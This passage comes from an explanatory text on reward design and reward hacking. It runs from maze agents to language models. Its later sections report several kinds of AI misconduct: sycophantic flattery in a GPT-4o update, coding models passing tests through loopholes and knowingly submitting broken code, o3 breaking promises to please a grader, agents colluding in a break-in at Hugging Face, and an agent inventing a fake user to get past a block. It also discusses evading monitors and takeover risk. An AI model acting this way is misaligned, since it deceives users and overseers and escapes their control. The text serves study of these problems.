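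The language model was better at judging paths than at planning them. It classified 77% of paths correctly as reaching the cheese or not, compared with 50% for guessing, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise a task it can't do.

However, their instructions told the model that the goal was for the mouse to reach the cheese and explained how to read the maze. The designer therefore has to state the intended goal correctly in words. The method also needs mazes with the cheese elsewhere, at least to run the mouse in. A designer who could train in those mazes with the true reward wouldn't need the language model, so the method is useful mainly where that reward isn't available. The researchers also describe training only one agent with each method, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much a random seed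 can matter.

### Does an agent come to want reward?

The cheese mouse learned entirely from reward, yet it passed up the reward when the cheese was moved. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued against the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is reward. Turner, who later supervised the study of the maze network, defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

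The argument depends on what reward does during training. The algorithm that trained the mouse is a *policy-gradient* method. The simplest such method uses the COACH update from an earlier section, with the return in place of the trainer's feedback. The return determines how strongly the update reinforces the computations that produced the action. The network doesn't need to receive this number. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out that the button controls its training, it still has no reason to press the button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and leave the robot less interested in rubbish.

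Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but most people don't make that their main aim. In the cheese maze, the goals "get the cheese", "get to the corner" and "get reward" all fit the training equally well.

Turner also doesn't think the mathematical guarantees settle the question. The guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and a robot that did this would soon destroy itself. A real agent may therefore never find out how much reward the button would bring.

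One of Shah and colleagues' experiments supports Turner's view. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and repeatedly lost points. The agent could observe its past rewards throughout, but it didn't change its behaviour to get more reward.

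Turner's claim is about policy-gradient training, where nobody programs the agent to search for reward. It doesn't cover agents like Knox and Stone's far-sighted ones, which planned ahead to collect reward and did worse at the task as a result.

Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning from comparisons, argued in a comment on Turner's essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get it more reward than trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the first approach over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added that reward and task nearly always differ a little. For example, an agent trained on human ratings can usually score slightly higher by working out which action the rater will like best. The cheese maze had no such differences, so an agent that aimed at reward itself had no advantage there.

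Steve Byrnes defended a softer version of Turner's view, that such an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. If it comes to care about the task first and understands its own situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

Turner had not analysed language models. Unlike the robot, they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so a policy of pleasing the grader is already available for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward optimisers more likely than the essay suggested, but still expects ordinary training not to produce them.

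The best evidence for Christiano's side comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the automatic grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

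| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In tests of coding style, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made it more responsive to the grader in particular, not just more obedient in general.

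This doesn't quite contradict Turner, because a model that breaks its promise both completes the task and pleases the grader, so the test doesn't make it choose between the two. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the model did choose the grader over the task. A user asked for an odd number, and the model gave an even one because a stray note indicated that a grader would reward it. But a model might also please its grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself, and the measurement can't separate that from wanting reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other possible motives close to reward-seeking, such as a model wanting to be deployed whether or not it gets a high reward.

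Turner's point that reward doesn't automatically become the agent's goal still holds, and the mouse in the corner illustrates it. But the o3 results show that training can bring a model that knows about graders considerably closer to having reward as its goal.

If a model learns this goal, the remedies for the cheese maze may not work. A mouse that heads for the corner loses reward when the cheese is somewhere else, so training can correct it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will score well however varied the training situations are. Its regret, measured by that reward, would be close to zero everywhere, so a program searching for high-regret situations would find nothing to train on.

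## Checking a reward function against the intended task

Most people who design rewards work by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had designed their latest reward this way. Eighteen had judged their rewards by watching a trained agent. Only two had scored example paths, which requires no training.

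The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to avoid hunger on as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

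With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards had a best policy that did the task. With food and water in opposite corners, 16 of the 30 (53%) did not. One participant chose these numbers:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Hungry | 0.3 | −1 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. But the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. An agent that gets there without becoming thirsty can eat for about ten steps, earning 0.7 more per step than it did at the water, or 7 in total. It then walks nine steps back while hungry and thirsty, losing 1.3 per step, or 11.7 in total.

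The participant had graded each situation separately, but the agent adds the grades up. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants designed rewards by grading situations, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. People who train agents with plus and minus keys make the same mistake. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added to it.

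Many participants also fitted the reward too closely to their own algorithm or settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had tried but not submitted a reward that did far better with a standard algorithm. With one such algorithm, an agent trained on a participant's early reward spent about 28 steps per training episode without hunger, compared with 0.2 for the reward that participant submitted.

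A designer can catch many of these errors with a few checks. The examples below start from a draft reward for the maze with the painters: −1 per step, +10 at the exit and −1 for entering each of the painters' three cells, with γ = 1 and a limit of 100 steps.

### Rank whole paths

The designer writes down a few complete paths, ranks them by preference, and calculates the return of each. If ranking them by return gives a different order, the reward function is wrong.

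| Path, best first | Draft reward | With −2 per painters' cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | −4 | −4 |
| Short route through the wet paint | −3 | −6 |
| Standing still for 100 steps | −100 | −100 |

The draft reward function fails because walking through the paint incurs a penalty of 3 and saves four steps. Doubling the paint penalty puts the paths in the right order.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this check to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crashing car a higher return. One of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash matters less.

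The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage. For a one-kilometre trip, Knox and colleagues estimated a return of 501 for crashing, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving safely. The figures depend on their assumptions about speed and distance, but no plausible change to them would reverse the order.

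The other two rewards ranked the paths correctly but accepted far too much risk. To measure this, the researchers looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have equal returns:

G(parked) = p G(arrives) + (1 − p) G(crashes)

For a reward designed for crossing an intersection, the three returns were −1, 0.8 and −10.1, which gives p = 0.835, so driving has the higher return as long as fewer than about one trip in six ends in a crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards gave driving the higher return at about one collision per kilometre, which the researchers roughly estimate is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

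Comparing outcomes that involve chance can also reveal faults in a reward function that don't show up when comparing single paths. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway has the same expected return as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

The check covers only the outcomes the designer lists, so a designer who never thinks of the painters will not rank a path through them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers working on driving still paid too little attention to reward design.

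### Look for positive reward cycles

Suppose the designer adds 2.5 for each step towards the exit, to speed up learning. The detour returns 26, the short route 19 and standing still −100, so these three are still ranked correctly. But a step forward now gives 1.5 and a step back gives −1, so each back-and-forth loop gains 0.5. An agent that counts its steps can pace at the start for 86 steps and then take the detour, for a return of 47.5.

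In this maze the designer can check every loop by hand. Reaching the exit ends the episode, so the agent can return to a cell only by retracing its steps or bumping into a wall. For each of the 22 pairs of neighbouring cells, stepping from one cell to the other and back should never give a net gain in reward. In a larger maze, a standard shortest-path algorithm can search for loops that give a net gain.

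A potential-based bonus would avoid the problem, but designers often mix ad hoc bonuses into the main reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and found bonuses or penalties that guided behaviour in 13 of them. One example was a penalty for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of the 13 papers, they examined eight closely, and none described its guidance separately from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. Knox recommends writing the true reward first and keeping any shaping reward in a separate function, so that the designer can plot both returns during training and see whether they diverge.

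### Calculate the return for doing nothing and for failing early

After removing the bonus, the designer considers the loose floor panel. Breaking the robot on the fifth step still stops the step penalties, so the return is −5, almost as good as the detour's −4. A penalty of 200 for breaking lowers the return to −205, well below the −100 for standing still.

That order depends on the time limit. If someone raises the limit to 300 steps, standing still returns −300 and breaking becomes attractive again. The designer therefore has to check the reward together with the rules for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten driving papers, and only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time steps and ending conditions.

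A heavy collision penalty can also teach an inexperienced agent not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The temporary reduction serves as a shaping reward, and the task stays the same.

The designer should also consider the case where the robot is left switched off. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* calls the value of this case the *baseline value* and counts anything below it as harm. The maze reward gives a switched-off robot 0, which is higher than the −4 for its best run. The agent can't act on this difference, but it would mislead someone who used returns to decide whether to deploy the robot. To avoid this, the exit reward has to reflect what the trip is worth.

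### Compute the best policy

In a small maze, the designer can calculate the best move in every cell with value iteration, the planning method from the human reward experiments, rather than guess which paths the agent might find.

With the panel repaired and a penalty of 2 for each painters' cell, the best policy from the starting cell is to take the detour. But from the top right corner, an agent gets a return of 0 by walking through the paint to the exit and −10 by turning back and taking the detour. It therefore walks through the paint, as it would from any of the last five cells of the top row. The agent could end up in one of those cells if its moves sometimes slip or if someone starts it in a different cell. To make it turn back even from the corner, the penalty has to be more than 5.33 per cell, so the designer raises it to 6.

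Booth and colleagues used value iteration to judge their participants' rewards. For each reward, they computed the best policy and counted the steps in which the agent was not hungry. They compared this count with that of a policy computed from the simple reward for not being hungry. They repeated this for all 12 placements of food and water, because a reward that works in one layout can fail in another.

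A designer can repeat the test after moving the exit. Knox describes a reward that penalises only moves that don't lead towards the goal. It produces the right behaviour in the original grid, but if someone moves the goal without changing the reward, the agent still heads for the old location. Unlike the mouse that ignored the moved cheese, this agent has learned exactly what its reward specifies.

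### Log the task metric separately

Larger tasks have too many states for this calculation, so the designer has to train an agent and measure what it does. For the maze, the log should include how often the agent reaches the exit without touching the paint, how often it breaks and how many steps it takes.

A robot can earn high reward and rarely fall while still moving in a way that is plainly wrong. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) removed a penalty on waist movement when training a simulated humanoid robot to walk, and the waist stayed jammed at its 45-degree limit on every step. This robot earned more reward than the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%), so finding the fault required measuring the waist angle.

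Averages can also hide failures. Bora's robot later had to lift one leg, and the training program made the task harder whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees). The robot kept both feet on the ground, and its lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees. The average error still stayed at 0.06 to 0.07 radians (about 3 to 4 degrees) because it was taken over ten joints and the whole movement. Bora recommends measuring the largest error and whether the foot leaves the ground. These examples come from one simulated robot, but an average can hide a large error in any task.

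Bora also found that random exploratory movements during training made the foot seem to reach more than 60% of its target height, even though the policy didn't lift it at all without them. So the designer should switch off exploration before measuring.

### Train with another algorithm

A reward function can also work only under the settings used to test it. The plain bonus of 0.1 for each step towards the exit, with +1 at the exit, works when γ = 0.9, because the short route has a return of 1.04 and pacing back and forth for ever has a return of 0.53. At γ = 0.99, pacing has the higher return, as in the earlier example.

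Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water task with Q-learning agents at different settings. They ranked the rewards by how many steps without hunger the agents achieved during training. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. One reward led to about 94,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm also reordered the rewards. The same reward came first for both algorithms in only one of six comparisons, and that reward was simply 1 for every step without hunger.

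Some algorithms also change the reward before the agent learns from it. Knox warns about *clipping*, which limits every reward to a fixed range. If a program clips the maze rewards to between −1 and 1, entering a painters' cell gives a reward of −1, the same as any other step. The total is then −8 for the short route and −12 for the detour, so the agent walks through the paint even if the designer chose the original rewards carefully.

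Rewards written by language models need the same checks. Bora cites recent work that uses these models to automate reward design for walking robots. A language model that revises its reward after each training run also designs by trial and error, so it could overfit the reward to one algorithm, as Booth's participants did. Ranking paths before training would give the model some information that doesn't depend on the algorithm.

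### Hackable rewards

A designer might hope to avoid all this by finding a simplified reward that can never mislead the agent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that such rewards hardly exist. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is the expected return under the true reward and J₂ is the expected return under the *proxy*, the reward used in training. If the pair is hackable, some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

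Suppose the designer values a clean exit at 10, an exit through the paint at 6 and never leaving at 0, while the proxy values are 10, 3 and 0. Both scales rank the three outcomes in the same order. But a policy that makes a clean exit half the time and otherwise never leaves has an expected value of 5 on both scales. That is below the exit through the paint on the designer's scale and above it on the proxy's, so the pair is hackable. To rule out such reversals for every probability of a clean exit, both scales must put the exit through the paint at the same fraction of the distance from worst to best.

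The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It requires the set of possible policies to contain an *open set*, roughly a policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The set of all policies that depend only on the current state meets the condition. The result still holds if the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

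The result changes if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one plan to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot can raise its proxy reward by cleaning the attic instead of the two other rooms, which lowers the true reward.

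Hackable proxies can still be useful. In the coin example, the clean detour is the best policy under both scales, so an agent that learns well from the proxy will do what the designer wants. The definition of hackability also counts policies that training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but the existence of such a policy would make its reward hackable. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every improvement on the proxy is safe, so Skalse and colleagues recommend validating the trained policy before deployment.

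*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what a designer worries about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses essentially the same definition and proves a result that rules out this kind of hacking for its repaired rewards.

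### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these checks depend on someone thinking of the right situation. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tried to make a robot cautious in situations nobody had considered. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and takes into account where the designer expected that reward to work.

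In one example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She prefers dirt to grass and doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava if that is the quickest way. But in a world without lava, a reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as Alice's, so the robot can't tell from her reward whether lava is acceptable.

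The robot calculates the probability of each possible true reward w by Bayes' rule:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

The vector φ records what the robot would encounter on average, such as the number of grass cells, if it followed the written reward in the training environment. The product w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. β is how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Z(w) corrects for true rewards under which almost any written reward would have done well.

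Suppose the designer of the maze set the reward at −1 per step and +10 at the exit before the painters arrived. The robot's camera now shows something unfamiliar in three cells, and the robot assigns equal probability to values of −10, 0 and +10 for each cell.

| Value of each unfamiliar cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −30 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| +10 | 30 | −4 |
| Average | 0 | −4 |

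A robot that maximised the average reward would still walk through the paint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the path with the best worst-case reward, which here is the detour.

They tested this on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Their robot avoided the lava far better than one that took the reward literally. This held even without a lava detector, when the robot received only 50 raw measurements for each cell, as long as the reward depended directly on those measurements. Both robots did worse when a program first classified each cell as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the program could mistake lava for the target. Their robot did worse because the classes were no longer a simple linear function of the measurements, which made it harder to infer which rewards fitted the designer's choice and how uncertain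 to be about them.

This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even good things such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. The method also has to solve a planning problem many times, and it can't recover the true reward if none of the candidate rewards is close to it.

A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them as independent pieces of evidence. The maze designer could write one reward for the maze with painters and another for the maze with the loose panel, without having to find numbers that work in both.

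Booth's study partly supports this approach, since many participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used software instead of people to supply the rewards, and their formula assumes that the designer's mistakes are random. Booth's participants tended to make the same mistake, and five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easiest layouts. A robot using this method could conclude from the reward that kept the agent at the water that the designer wanted it to drink continuously.

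## The same gap in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. They then train it with rewards, and it learns much as the maze agent did. The model writes a reply or works through a task, and a person or program rewards the result.

| In the maze | In a conversation | In a programming task |
|---|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far | The task, the files and the results of earlier commands |
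| Action | The next piece of text | The next piece of text or command |
| Episode | One reply | One work session |
| Exit | A person's approval, or a reward model's prediction of it | A passed automatic test |
| Wet paint that no rule penalises | A false claim that the person doesn't notice | A fault that no test checks |

Developers usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when it chooses them: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written principles, and whether users like them.

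People's approval can reflect qualities that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as tone or tact. But people can only approve of what they notice, and they usually judge a reply before acting on it. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like a confident "yes" and find out months later that it was bad advice.

An automatic test avoids the errors that tiredness and charm can cause in human judgments, but it checks only the cases its writer included. A program can pass the test and still fail on other inputs or delete a file that the test doesn't check.

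*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many by exploiting a reward. It concludes that large models trained on internet text have not solved the older problems and can make them worse. A collection of anecdotes can't show how common such failures are.

### A model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call *sycophancy*. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

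The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI partly blamed these ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the shift larger. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

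An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The model trains on a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight of user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
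| 75% | 0.625 | 0.825 |

When user ratings carry less than 50% of the weight, the honest reply still earns more reward, so a developer who tested the model would see little wrong. Two changes that each shift 30% of the weight to user ratings would both pass such a test alone. Together they shift 60%, and the flattering reply then earns more.

OpenAI's review before the release didn't stop it. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the task metric, much like the new reward, could miss sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

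The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but less with advice whose flaws they never discover, because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

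### Code that passes without working

Suppose a model is asked to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the test runs the program on 3, 1, 2 and checks that the result equals 1, 2, 3. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. So will a program that returns an object built to count as equal to anything. The second trick works on every test of this kind, so a model that learns it can pass them without writing a program that sorts.

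In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes, including the object that equals everything. Their main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model saw only the problem, not the tests, and its reward was the share of training tests that its program passed. This partial credit let it learn before it could solve a whole problem. The researchers also ran each program through a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

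Both pass rates rose at first. The rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near training step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the rate on the training tests climbed to 86%. Someone who logged only the reward would have thought the model was still improving. By the end, the researchers counted about 65% of its programs as hacks, meaning that they passed at least 80% of the training tests but less than 10% of the complete tests.

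These figures show how far training can push a model to exploit a loophole once one exists. They don't measure how often commercial models cheat, because the researchers left the loopholes open on purpose. The model was capable of better work, since it solved far more of the problems honestly at step 100 than at the end of training.

### What the model learns before it cheats

Beigi and colleagues wanted to know what the model had learned before the cheating became common. At many points in training, they showed it a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why it might pass even if it didn't work. Two other language models scored the answers. In an audit of 100 examples for each type of question, their combined labels matched human judgements 92% of the time.

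| Training step | What had emerged |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judging whether a program really solves the problem |
| 47 | Predicting whether the tests will accept it |
| 103 | Explaining how a program could exploit the tests |
| 164 | Sustained cheating, in at least a quarter of programs |

The model could therefore explain the gap between test and task about 60 steps before it regularly exploited that gap. The researchers call the three abilities together PRIME, and they score a model by how often it shows all three when asked about programs that cheat. A high score was a useful warning of later cheating. Versions of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time but had high scores cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later, while versions that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

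The model's reasoning about the cheating programs also changed. At step 40, it argued in 82% of cases that such a program was a correct solution. By step 200, it did so in only 14% of cases, and in 74% it acknowledged that the output was wrong. In one example from step 140, the model wrote that its program didn't solve the problem and continued, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." The mouse that ran to the corner, by contrast, gave no sign of having represented its designer's goal and set it aside.

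A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it understands a loophole. When Beigi and colleagues questioned a model directly, about a third of the understanding of loopholes they found was missing from the reasoning it wrote while working. Monitors depend heavily on that reasoning. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026), for example, language models judged recorded programming sessions in which models had received prompts to cheat. With false alarms on 5% of honest sessions, the judges caught 62% of the cheating when they could read the reasoning, but only 44% when they saw just the commands and their results.

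### Fixing the tests

The obvious fix is to close the loopholes. Beigi and colleagues took a copy of the model from step 180, when it was cheating about 40% of the time, and kept training it with the complete tests as the reward. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while honest solutions became more common again.

The model's PRIME score hardly moved during this training, and only random rewards brought it back down. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, the model returned to sustained cheating in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The better reward had changed the model's behavior without removing what it had learned about the loopholes.

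Closing only some of the loopholes helped much less. When the researchers blocked two of the three, the model switched to the third and used it in roughly 50 to 60% of its programs. The model got better at explaining this loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began to use it more.

Beigi and colleagues also tried to remove the abilities directly by deleting the matching patterns from the network's internal activity. This lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected the model's accuracy on programming problems without a test to exploit. But it also reduced partly honest solutions and increased ordinary failures, so they don't recommend it as a clean fix.

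### Effects outside the task

A Q-table for one maze contains nothing about any other task, so a bad reward can do no damage elsewhere, whereas a language model uses the same network for every task. Beigi and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including one that Anthropic researchers published in November 2025, for the finding that training on exploitable programming tests can spread to unrelated tasks. The affected models pretended to share their trainers' aims, made up goals and committed sabotage.

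Their own evidence on this point is a correlation. They gave each saved version of the model a set of non-programming questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. The PRIME score accounted for 77% of the variation in how often the answers were misaligned. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate to some extent, but the PRIME score rose about 45 steps before the rate of misaligned answers did. The score is therefore a plausible early warning, though something else in the training could have caused both increases.

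A faulty test may cause problems beyond the task it checks. If a model cheats on a sorting exercise, those wider problems may matter more than the useless sorting program.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

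Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had accidentally received tasks that were impossible as specified. Their situation was like that of a maze agent rewarded for reaching an exit that doesn't exist.

The Decoder reported an early account that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. METR concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents thought the program would check how they had obtained each answer and reject any obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, much of their effort went into satisfying a check that OpenAI had never implemented.

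The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, so a missing instruction can't fully explain what they did.

METR's account has limits. Its researchers had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse much of it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Some of the activity was missing from their data. The investigation covered only a few days of an evaluation, so it can't establish which parts of training produced the motive. METR has asked AI companies to investigate that question after serious incidents, preferably with independent researchers.

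### Where the maze comparison fails

The maze agent walked through wet paint because nothing in its state or reward represented the paint. A language model starts with a great deal of information about what people want, because it has trained on many descriptions of painters, wet paint and annoyed customers. It may avoid the paint without a penalty or even an instruction. In many cases the model can fill the gap between reward and intent by itself, which is an advantage over every agent in the earlier experiments.

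The designer can also state the goal in words, such as "go round the bottom, because painters are working on the right". The maze designer had to turn that sentence into numbers and check that they added up. But Belenky and colleagues point out that a task description rarely specifies everything the user wants, so the easiest plan that fits the description may be one the user would have refused.

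Neither advantage helps much if training rewards the model for ignoring what it knows. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The maze can illustrate this. In the previous section, the designer settled on a penalty of 6 for each of the painters' three cells, or 18 in total. Suppose the agent now receives that penalty only if a camera catches it in the paint.

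| Chance that the camera catches the agent | Short route through the paint | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −18 | −4 |
| 50% | −9 | −4 |
| 22% | −4 | −4 |
| 10% | −1.8 | −4 |

When the chance of being caught is 50%, the agent takes the detour, and training seems to have taught it to respect the rule. If it then learns to avoid the camera and its chance of being caught falls to 10%, the short route becomes the best policy again. The designer could raise the total penalty to 90, but the short route would still be the best policy if the risk fell below 4.4%. Baum warns that more training can make such an agent less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem.

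Baum describes the resulting attitude as treating rules as obstacles rather than evidence of what people intend. The robot that avoided lava in the previous section did the reverse. A language model could do so far better than that robot, but a reward for undetected violations discourages this.

The analysis also predicts *motivated reasoning*, in which a model finds arguments for whatever earns the most reward. The model in Beigi's experiment did something similar at step 40, when it usually defended cheating programs as correct. Later, it still cheated but no longer defended the programs.

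A third difference makes language models harder to supervise than the maze agent. The Q-learning agent could discover a loophole only by chance, whereas a language model can infer that it probably has a grader, guess what the grader checks and search for a way round those checks. Such a guess can strongly influence behaviour. In the o3 experiments described earlier, a model kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader rewarded.

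This also weakens some of the checks that worked in the maze. A designer can find out what the mouse has learned by moving the cheese and watching. The mouse can't tell that it's being tested, but a language model sometimes can. Baum argues that a model that can distinguish safety training from ordinary task training could learn to follow safety rules only during safety training. Comparing the rewards of whole paths before training still works, because it doesn't involve the model. But nobody can list all the possible work sessions or calculate the best policy, as the maze designer could.

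### A warning about training for high scores

Paul Christiano, who led the early work on learning from human comparisons, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By this he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he estimated that the chance for the next year alone was closer to 10% than 1%.

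Training with rewards favours high scores, whether or not they reflect help that anyone wanted. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, called learning from human feedback a temporary band-aid for this reason. Christiano gave the example of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude in a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. When a person blocked its task, the agent invented a second user to make its harmful request look reasonable.

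Christiano added that models can detect when someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Hinton worried that people will have to judge systems much more intelligent than themselves, which he compared to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

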